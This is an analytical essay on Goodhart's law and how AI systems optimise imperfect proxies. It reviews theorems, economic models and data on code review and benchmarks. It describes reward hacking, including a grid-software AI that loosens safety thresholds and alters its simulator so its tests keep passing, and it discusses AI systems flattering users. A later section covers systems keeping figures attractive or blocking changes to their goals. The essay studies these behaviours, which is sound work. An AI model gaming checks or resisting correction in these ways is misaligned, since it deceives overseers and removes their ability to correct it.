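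Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. With all four in the proxy, the highest possible total is 20. If omitted attributes can't fall below zero, a proxy that adds up three of them leads to a total of 17.3, one with two leads to 14.1, and one with a single attribute leads to 10. In this version, each additional attribute that people learn to measure improves the outcome, as expected on the improvement view.

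Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when the loss has no such limit. Their condition is that, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach it form a *compact* set, which is roughly a set that doesn't extend forever in any direction. This means people can't let one attribute sink indefinitely and make up for it with gains elsewhere. The condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, meaning that true value ends up below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the reviews published with NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer summarized this as roughly saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The theorem therefore shows how a search can reach a disaster, but it assumes that the disaster is possible.

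### When the proxy leaves people worse off

Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, with these floors, it does not guarantee a loss. If the city starts with 2 units of each good, its true value is 4. The system still drives trust to zero, but the total rises to 4.25, so the city gains even though the condition holds.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point. Neth takes the same example and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total x + y into a score between 0 and 1. The curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the system still drives trust to zero. But the condition now fails, because no state can score below 0.

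He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. A city that starts with 3 of each good satisfies both conditions, because its starting state is worth 6 and no state without trust is worth more than 4.25. A city that starts with 2 of each satisfies only Minimal Balance. So the danger from a proxy depends partly on how much people already have.

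Neth also compares the loss with what people would have to give up to avoid it. In the example, the best outcome is worth about 2.4 more than the outcome of maximising the proxy. If people could discover and pursue the true value by giving up less than that, they should do so. If they would have to give up more, they should use the proxy, provided that it improves on doing nothing. On this account, proxy failure is easier to avoid when measurement takes fewer resources, so the improvement view and Neth's model are compatible wherever resources are the only obstacle.

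He acknowledges that his conditions describe where the search ends but not how long it takes to get there. A city might replace its AI system long before trust reached zero.

### Changing the measure along the way

These results concern a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people do better if they can update it as the system works. In one version, people repeatedly choose two attributes for the proxy, the one where a given amount of resources currently adds the most value and the one where it adds the least. The system then moves resources from the second to the first while everything else stays constant. Under the same compactness condition, repeating this leads to the best state.

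Neth replies that the method needs the measurements whose absence created the problem. People would have to be able to measure every attribute, at least in principle, and know how much each contributes to true value. The system would also have to hold the other attributes constant, including those that nobody measures.

His own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires people to know only whether life is getting better or worse. They let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop when life gets worse, and then try to build a better proxy. But harm may appear late, as it did when Facebook removed its quality checks. Even if residents can tell that their city is getting worse, they may not know whether the AI system, a recession or something else is responsible. The method also relies on the system letting people switch it off.

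Measurements that are too slow or expensive to train on could still show when to stop training. This helps the improvement view, because someone who expects AI to supply more of these measurements can answer Neth with an argument that the theorems on fixed proxies do not address.

### Goods that move together

The models also assume that the AI system can freely trade one good for another within the budget. After hearing Hadfield-Menell present the argument, a member of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, objected that real goods are often hard to separate. A system chooses among a set of actions much smaller than the set of possible states of the world, and each action affects many things that people value. It is hard to raise one good without raising another that usually accompanies it, and harder still to raise several without raising the next.

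In the two-good example, suppose that residents who distrust the police stop reporting suspicious behaviour, so trust can't fall below half the level of burglary prevention. A system that maximises x then stops at x = 4 and y = 2, since 2⁴ + 2² = 20. The true value is 6, the same as at the start, rather than the 4.25 it would be without this link. If a more capable system found a way to prevent burglaries without residents' help, such as by tracking everyone's movements, burglary prevention would no longer depend on trust, and trust would fall to zero.

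According to this objection, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still lead to roughly the right result, because the system is not yet able to separate the goods the proxy includes from those it omits. This margin of error shrinks as systems become more capable, while better methods of learning what people value bring proxies closer to the true goal. The critic did not claim to know which would happen faster.

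According to Neth, such links fail because a strong search moves resources away from everything the proxy omits, so a correlation that held before the search may not hold afterward. This does not show that every link will break, since some may depend on facts that no police plan can change.

Another reader of the exchange complained that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had chosen a setting in which Goodhart's law was bound to cause trouble. They assume that every good uses up resources, which makes trade-offs unavoidable, and this reader thought that assumption was false more often than not. A third reader replied that the gap can close too slowly in more ways than it can close quickly enough, so the burden of proof is on the optimists. But the number of ways doesn't show which are likely, and a developer who keeps testing a proxy isn't choosing among them at random.

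### Specifying more variables

If the trouble comes from what a proxy omits, one solution is to omit less, as a participant in a LessWrong discussion proposed. The participant argued that people who complain about Goodhart's law have usually left several requirements unstated inside the word "good". A car dealer who pays staff for each car sold will find them selling at a loss, but can add profit to the formula. The participant's remedy is to imagine in advance how a target could go wrong and add variables that would prevent it.

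This is sound advice for a car dealership, and the content example above shows the benefit of each added variable. Another participant doubted that it would work for harder concepts. People have tried for millennia to define "good", and even temperature, a far simpler concept, took centuries. After people agree on the first nine variables, the 184th may turn out to interact with two others that nobody had thought worth noticing.

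Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to show that a complete list is out of reach for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. *Reward hacking* is their term for earning a high score without doing what people wanted. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, N in all.
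2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is less than N.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does a certain share of the possible pairs of tools.

The second axiom already rules out a complete evaluation. What the first four then establish is where the system's effort goes.

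Wang and Huang write wᵢ for how much people care about quality i, and rᵢ for how much the reward depends on it. A number λ between 0 and 1 stands for how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the goal that people wanted it to adopt. They estimate λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation. Their *distortion index* is

Dᵢ = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ)

for a quality that the evaluation covers, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ for one that it omits. Omitted qualities always have the lowest index. The first proposition follows: if returns to effort diminish, the system never puts more effort into an omitted quality than people would want, and usually puts in less. The result is worse than the best possible one.

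Suppose a police plan should prevent burglary and build trust, which matter equally, and quality on each grows with the square root of effort. The evaluation covers only burglary, which it weights correctly, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 1 for burglary and 0.5 for trust, so the system devotes 80% of its effort to burglary instead of half, and the plan is worth about 5% less than the best one. With λ at 0.9, 99% of the effort goes to burglary and the loss is about 23%. By the proposition, there is always some loss, but it can be small, and putting more weight on the goal itself in the system's objective reduces it even if the evaluation does not improve.

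Wang and Huang propose computing the index before a system is released. In their example of flattery, a reward model overvalues users' satisfaction relative to accuracy, so the index for satisfaction is too high and the system learns to please. The calculation uses the reward model's internal structure, which developers can inspect in a way that no employer can inspect a manager's judgement. But it also needs the weights wᵢ and a list of the relevant qualities, so the index leaves out any quality that nobody has thought of.

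They mistakenly treat an index below 1 for a covered quality as a sign that the system neglects it. With a fixed budget, only the relative values matter. If the reward in the police example gave burglary 90% of its proper weight, burglary's index would be 0.95, but the system would devote 78% of its effort to burglary. The mistake does not affect the first proposition, but it could mislead a developer who used the index to decide what to fix.

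### Coverage as tools multiply

The fifth axiom leads to Wang and Huang's second proposition. A system with T tools has at least

N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. For instance, a police system might search crime records correctly and draw maps correctly, but plot the wrong records on the map. Each check costs at least some amount c to build and maintain, so a budget C(T) pays for at most C(T)/c checks. If the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

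Suppose that every pair of tools interacts, so that α = 1, and that developers can afford five checks per tool.

| Tools | Dimensions of quality (at least) | Checks | Share covered (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% |

The collapse comes much later if few tools interact. If one pair in a hundred interacts, a system with 100 tools has at least about 150 dimensions of quality, and 500 checks would be more than enough. Coverage would not fall to about 10% until the system had 10,000 tools. Wang and Huang do not estimate α for any real system.

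The proposition also depends on the cost of a check having a fixed minimum. Wang and Huang defend their budget assumption by noting that adding a tool takes a roughly constant amount of work, whereas testing it with every existing tool takes more work each time. But on the improvement view, AI will make checking cheaper. To cover all 5,050 dimensions with the money that now buys 500 checks, the cost of a check would have to fall to about a tenth of its current level. At 1,000 tools, it would have to fall to a hundredth. If costs kept falling at this rate, coverage would not collapse. The proposition shows how fast checking must become cheaper, but not that this is impossible.

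Wang and Huang consider another possible solution, a single reward model that judges the whole piece of work at once. They object that one score gives only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model that produces it, and so covers less than a list of checks. This objection is weak because in Wang and Huang's own model, people's true objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that matched it would cover everything. The score must respond correctly to each quality, including how well the tools work together, and the number of scores doesn't determine whether it does.

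They also acknowledge that qualities can be linked, so that effort on a covered quality also improves an omitted one. Such links reduce the distortion but don't remove it unless every omitted quality is perfectly tied to the covered ones. To test the second proposition, they suggest giving the same AI model more tools and seeing whether its work gets worse in ways the evaluation does not cover. They report no such experiment, and their further claim that sufficiently capable agents will degrade the evaluation itself is a conjecture.

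### How much a safe objective must contain

Wang and Huang count checks, whereas Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count bits of information about what people want. They ask how many bits an objective must contain to be safe when an extremely capable system pursues it. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes. Other objectives score actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would have done.

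Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Developers can forbid either trick once they have thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance, which is in effect their answer to the proposal to specify more variables.

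To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. In one, a system acts without any information about the world or about people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best average result of acting this way is the *contemporary value*, V₀, which they think of as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. In the other, a superintelligent system pursues an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of the world. It might rearrange everything into a state that scores well on the objective but is worthless to people. The best average result of this kind is the *primordial value*, V̄, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results.

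A catastrophe is an average result below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀. The definition is relative, so with the threshold at V₀, a system that did slightly worse than the untrained robot would count as catastrophic. The word has its ordinary meaning only when the gap between the two ends of that range is large, as Marklund and colleagues expect it to be.

Their first theorem gives the least information that an objective must contain if the system's average result is to reach the threshold:

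bits ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest *attainability* of any outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the average chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried. The function d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how much information it takes to raise a chance of success from b to a.

An example with invented numbers shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, people want the system to end up at a safe one at least half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designer must write the objective before knowing which. The system will choose the outcome in the possible group that scores highest on the objective, so the designer has to make the top-scoring outcome safe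 in about half of the 1,000 groups. Raising a group's chance of having a safe top-scoring outcome from 1% to 50% takes d(0.5, 0.01) ≈ 2.3 bits, or about 2,300 bits for all the groups.

That is the length of a short email. The result is alarming only if attainability is very low or safe outcomes are extremely rare. Marklund and colleagues argue that both are true of the software example. They suggest that a full record of one outcome could take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones prove impossible.

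The estimate of terabytes seems too high. The formula counts the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which may be far less than a full description of one. If only one outcome in 10³⁰ were safe, picking one out would take about 100 bits. With 1% of outcomes safe and a one-in-a-billion chance of attaining each, the objective would need about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A rater who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so supplying that much information this way would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. But people also reveal what they want in the books and articles that developers already use to train AI systems. Nobody has measured either quantity in the formula for a real system, so the theorem does not establish that the information is out of reach.

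### Similar outcomes and objectives that change

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. This is false of human preferences, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into clusters. Every outcome within a cluster is equally good, and the values of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

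They then argue that the required information would hardly shrink, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. Their calculation makes the stronger assumption that when one outcome in a cluster is possible, all are. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, so the multiplier 1/p falls from a million to less than two. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends heavily on how well judgements about some outcomes extend to others, which is also what Ngo and Christiano disagreed about.

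Both theorems fix the objective before the system learns about its surroundings, which Marklund and colleagues say is clearly not the best approach. A system that kept learning what people want could receive feedback as it acted, ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and learn from its surroundings, so the designer would not need to foresee every group of outcomes. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also note that developers often train a system, stop early, and release it without further changes. Such a system does not explicitly maximise any objective once it is in use, and they leave open when it would behave as if it did.

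Their third result concerns weaker systems. They penalise the system for departing from the harmless, uninformed ways of acting, and reduce the pressure on it to maximise its objective. However few bits the objective may contain, some choice of objective and pressure then gives an average result better than V₀. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". A system with limited capability can therefore do better than an unlimited one pursuing the same poor objective. The result requires that some of the harmless ways of acting are better than others in the real world, so that even a little information helps to choose among them.

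Developers already do something similar when they keep a system close to its earlier behaviour during training or stop training early. But the result only shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, not how to find them. The limit also reduces some of the benefits of a more capable system.

### Small errors and large losses

These arguments leave it unclear how good a measure has to be. If a reward model scores every available plan within ε points of its true value, the plan it ranks highest is at most 2ε points worse than the best plan. The worst case is that it scores the top-ranked plan ε too high and the best plan ε too low. This holds however hard the system searches. If ε is small, the measure is still a proxy, but optimising it does little harm.

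Accuracy on average gives no such guarantee. Suppose the police AI can choose among a million plans worth between 0 and 100 points, and the reward model is accurate to within one point for all but one of them. The best plan is worth 90 points, so the model scores it at 91 at most. The exception is a plan that would destroy residents' trust. It is worth 10 points, but the model scores it at 95. The model's average error is at most about one point, and a test on a random sample of plans would almost certainly miss the flaw. A system that searches all million plans for the highest score will choose the plan that destroys trust.

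The proxy view is strongest against measures of this kind. Developers can test a reward model on the plans they have, but a strong search will look for new ones, including plans that no person would have proposed. The models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth are extreme versions of this problem, since a proxy that omits trust can be accurate about every plan that does not affect trust and badly wrong about one that destroys it. How quickly the loss grows as the search becomes stronger depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Mathematical results on the tails of measurement error address this question.

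Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should assume the worst about errors whose shape they do not know. Even if an objective were perfect, training would only approximate it, because the model is limited in size, the data are finite and the computation stops before finding the best solution. In practice, the objective will also differ from what the developers intended. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, Maier and colleagues say, nobody can tell which are harmless and which lead to failure under strong optimisation, or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems.

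The premises support caution better than they support the prediction that failure is the default. Being unable to show that an error is harmless is not evidence that it is harmful, but it is a good reason to demand evidence before relying on a system for something irreversible. If the police AI considered only 1,000 plans chosen at random, it would have a 0.1% chance of finding the dangerous one, and the best plan it found would probably be only a little worse than the best of the million. The developers could check that plan by hand before the force adopted it. But they cannot calculate how large a search is safe without knowing how many dangerous plans there are.

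## The case that measurement improves but falls behind what AI can do

Someone who fully accepts the improvement view can still expect serious harm, because better measures may arrive after AI systems have acted on worse ones. Suppose researchers need five years to build a reliable early index of a youth programme's effect on crime, while developers update the police force's advisory system every month. The developers would update the system sixty times on cruder measures before the index existed. On the race view, the danger depends on how much people have handed over to AI by the time they can measure the result, and whether they can still take it back, even if every good eventually becomes measurable.

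### Two cost curves

Three business-school researchers, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, give this view its most detailed form in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In the simple version of their model, tasks run from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Automating task *i* costs

c_A(i) = i / K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. Companies automate a task when this cost is below the wage, w. Checking the result costs

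c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where t(i) is the time before the truth about the outcome emerges and S is the stock of human experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting for them. As before, people check only if this cost is below their budget, B.

In an invented example, the wage is £400 a day, the budget for each check is £2,000 and the experience stock is 20. Checking a change in patrols that shows its effect after 30 days costs 400 × 30 / 20 = £600, which is within budget. Checking a burglary scheme that shows its effect after 60 days costs £1,200, which is also within budget. Checking the ten-year youth programme would cost £73,000, so nobody checks it. If the experience stock fell to 10, checking the burglary scheme would cost £2,400, so it would go unchecked too.

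The two conditions sort work into four regimes. The examples from the police force are only illustrations.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Drawing up a shift rota |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a ten-year prevention plan |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a patrol car |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Earning a neighbourhood's trust |

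As K grows, tasks move from the bottom two rows to the top two, and eventually every task is cheap to automate. Nothing comparable lowers the cost of checking, so the Runaway Risk Zone grows. This also widens the gap between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the *measurability gap*.

Much of this result comes from assuming that automation depends on a resource that can grow without limit and checking depends on one that cannot. The formula for checking also counts waiting as work. The crime survey covers events up to two years old, but nobody pays an expert for two years of waiting. Catalini and colleagues answer that checkers are paid more for taking responsibility than for their hours, since an expert who vouches for a ten-year plan is answerable for ten years, but this describes an insurer better than a statistician.

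### Why unchecked work piles up

Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use AI even where they cannot check the results, because each company pays the full cost of its own checks but bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Checking also produces tools and precedents that competitors can use for free, which further weakens the incentive to check. Unchecked work also looks fine at first. In one of their examples, an AI tutor raises students' satisfaction by giving them the answers, and the lost learning shows up much later.

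They write the volume of harmful output as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work that AI systems do, s is the share that people reliably check, and τ is how closely the systems' behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. With L at 1,000, s at 60% and τ at 0.9, X is 40. If the amount of work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, X is 400. To hold it at 40, people would have to check 96% of the work. Checking can improve a great deal, from 60% to 90% say, and X will still rise to 100.

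Two further mechanisms reduce people's ability to check. The first, which Catalini and colleagues call the *missing junior loop*, is that people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, so a company that automates its junior jobs stops producing senior checkers. They cite 2025 research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the mechanism, but a shortage of experienced checkers would take years to appear. The second, the *codifier's curse*, is that every correction an expert makes becomes training data that helps automate the expert's own job.

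The model is inconsistent about how losing experience affects the cost of checking. In the basic version wages are fixed, so less experience makes checking more expensive, as in the burglary example. But when Catalini and colleagues consider wages that rise faster than experience does, their formula makes checking cheaper as experience falls, because the remaining staff cost so much less. For the missing junior loop to hold in that case, pay at every level of experience would have to rise as experts become scarce. That is plausible, but they have not yet worked it out.

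They think the outcome can be changed. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause would raise B, practice in simulations would replace some of the lost experience, and tools that summarise an AI system's behaviour would shorten the wait for the truth, as the surrogate index already does in some cases.

### Letting AI do the checking

The weakest premise is that checking stays tied to human time. If AI makes everything else cheap, it should make checking cheap as well. Catalini and colleagues accept that companies will try to check with AI, and they set the cost of checking at the lower of the human price and a computing price that falls as K grows.

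Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker tends to make the same mistakes as the AI system it checks. Suppose one piece of work in ten contains a serious error and the checker misses one error in ten. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, one piece in a hundred is approved with an error. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots exactly, ten in a hundred are. The paper represents this with a factor κ, which it takes to be much greater than 1. The systems' behaviour drifts from what people intended at a speed proportional to the measurability gap, and AI checking multiplies that speed by κ.

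The value of κ is assumed, not measured. In the model, if AI checks halved the gap and κ were 10, behaviour would drift five times as fast as it would with those tasks left unchecked. This is odd, because a useless check cannot make the work worse by itself. It does harm only if people respond by handing over more work or by dropping human checks they would otherwise have made. So the argument depends on how people behave once AI checks are introduced, which companies' records can show.

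Catalini and colleagues also make an exception for what they call easy verification, where checking an answer takes far less effort than understanding how the system found it. Their examples are mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures. For work like this, checking can keep up with production, and Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation applies. How far the exception extends depends partly on whether raters with AI help can stay ahead of the systems they rate.

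### What happened to code review

Software is a good test because programmers have long checked each other's work and kept records of it. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, the paper compares the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose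 use stayed the same in those months. Its preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

The company had turned a proxy into a target, so He and colleagues looked for signs of gaming. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have been the obvious way to raise the number of pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The number of pull requests remained a reasonably good measure of activity, but it did not measure changes in review.

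Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table gives these shares as counts, which assumes that the shares and the growth figure start from the same months.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
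|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no human | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

The amount of human checking more than doubled, while the amount of work that no human had read grew ninefold. The race view predicts this pattern. Humans also reviewed a smaller share of the work as AI review spread, which is the behaviour that the argument about AI checkers depends on.

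It is less clear whether anything went wrong as a result. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. A defender of the improvement view can argue that AI made code easier to check about as fast as it made code easier to write. He et al. are more cautious, because these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show whether AI reviewers are working well or the damage has yet to surface. People who hold the race view worry about the second possibility.

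Programmers' accounts are mixed. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who had used AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Most developers also said their reviews now concentrated on design and intent, because AI dealt with many smaller faults. But 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. And 47% said their reviews fell short of what they wanted more often than before, while 19% said less often.

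Developers who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that people with too much to review turn to AI, so this does not show that the tools fail, but it does suggest that they had not removed the backlog. The survey is limited by its reliance on self-reports, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source code published by 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific contributors. Among a group called "fleet operators", the rate dropped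 below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Review may therefore seem to be falling behind AI partly because some people already often skipped it.

### Slowing down or going unchecked

When human attention is scarce, work can wait until someone has time for it, or it can go ahead without a proper check. The race view requires that work often go ahead without one, but the most extensive data suggest that it mostly waits.

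Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who did not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of versions released to users by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

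They attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two work only in fixed proportions, so at 0.25 extra AI effort is of limited use without extra human effort. The bottleneck could be review, but it could also be deciding what to build or finding people who want it.

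This finding both supports and weakens the race view. It confirms that human work has not sped up along with AI, but it also means that this bottleneck has kept much of the extra code from reaching anyone it could harm. He and colleagues' company, by contrast, merged most of the extra code, perhaps because it had set a target and had AI reviewers available. If so, unchecked work builds up where managers reward speed and have something that looks like a check.

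### Tests that AI systems outgrow

The tools for measuring AI systems show a similar lag. SWE-bench is a benchmark that asks AI systems to repair faults in real software and grades the repairs with automatic checks. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, scores rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems. The auditors examined the 138 problems that AI systems often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of all 500 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. The auditors also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training.

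Faults like these matter little when a system solves only a third of the problems, because it fails mostly for lack of ability. As systems improve, faulty problems account for a growing share of the remaining failures, so the test becomes less informative just when people most want to compare the best systems. The audit is an example of measurement improving, but it came after developers had long competed on the scores.

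METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Better tasks would extend the range, but tasks that take weeks are slow to write and to test on people. This kind of checking is limited by human time, at least until someone finds a way to calibrate long tasks without people.

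When a test can no longer measure what AI systems can do, the danger comes from companies continuing to release those systems, not from the test's failure itself. A police force would run a similar risk if it kept relying on an adviser whose plans had become too long to evaluate.

### How a bad proxy could become permanent

This lag need not be disastrous if people can replace a bad measure once a better one arrives. Clarke's five mechanisms are reasons they might not. He treats the first three mainly as causes of delay and the last two as ways the failure could become permanent. Nearly all his precedents are cases where people failed to change course, and he lists searching for counterexamples as future work.

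The first argument is that competition leads everyone to adopt proxies, though this doesn't show that the alternatives were better. Clarke's example is police departments that keep using biased software to predict crime because it meets their targets more cheaply than hiring staff to think about fairness. He compares this to New Zealand, where Māori tribes sold land for guns because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, and the tribes collectively lost control of the country. Shah objected to the police example, saying that if the choice is between less crime with a biased program and more crime with biased officers, people might choose the program even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this, but wanted the risk of entrenchment counted against the program.

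Lobbying is the second mechanism. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, and five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 trying to weaken European climate law. These sums indicate how much the companies wanted to stop the rules, but not how often they succeeded. Any delay they did win is hardly permanent if they have to keep spending money every year to maintain it.

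The third is honest uncertainty about whether anything is wrong while the figures keep rising, and this is where slow measurement does the most direct damage. But people would have the same uncertainty if the proxies were working. Clarke himself suggests that the pressure on academics to publish may do more good than harm, despite its distortions. He also lists as a possible outcome a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies along the way. And people can sometimes resolve the uncertainty with little effort. Clarke reports that when New York's recorded crime was down by 80%, police officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%.

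Dependence is harder to reverse. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most of the schools that train them, and after a generation nobody could take the work back. This is the missing junior loop at the scale of a society. Clarke compares AI to electricity, which people would not give up even if research showed that it would make the distant future worse, though he also expects that they would look for ways to modify the network, which weakens the comparison. People can depend on an AI adviser without depending on the particular number it maximises. A police force that could not function without its adviser could still retrain it on a better measure, if enough people were left who could tell which measure was better.

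Finally, the AI systems themselves might resist oversight. They might keep the figures so attractive that nobody looks further, or block attempts to change their goals, because any change would lower their scores. How much they resist depends on how widely and how far ahead they plan. Clarke thinks that a police system with limited resources, rewarded for having few complaints by the end of the day, would not run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. It might still offer better protection to people who do not complain. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to build systems that plan over long periods, because such systems are worth more. Shah expected AI systems to stay fairly modular and to communicate in ordinary language, which would make them easier to supervise, though he did not regard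 that argument as strong. A more accurate victim survey would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will choose to build.

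## Which kinds of Goodhart failure shrink as measurement improves

Measurement can improve when typical errors get smaller, when the worst errors get rarer, or when people learn more about what causes what. Each improvement reduces some Goodhart failures but does little to reduce others, so the improvement view and the proxy view can be right about different cases. Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

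### Regressional Goodhart

Picking whatever scores highest also favors options whose scores are too high by chance. A basketball coach who chooses players by height alone will get better players than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give this example in *Embedded Agency* and note that the effect is also called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a police force scores many patrol plans with a small victim survey. The plans' true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score m is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of s. Among plans with score m, the average true value is then

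m / (1 + s),

because only 1/(1 + s) of the variation in scores comes from real differences between plans. If s is 1, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. If s is 0.01, it is worth 3.96. In a simple random survey the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of interviews, so that improvement takes a hundred times as many.

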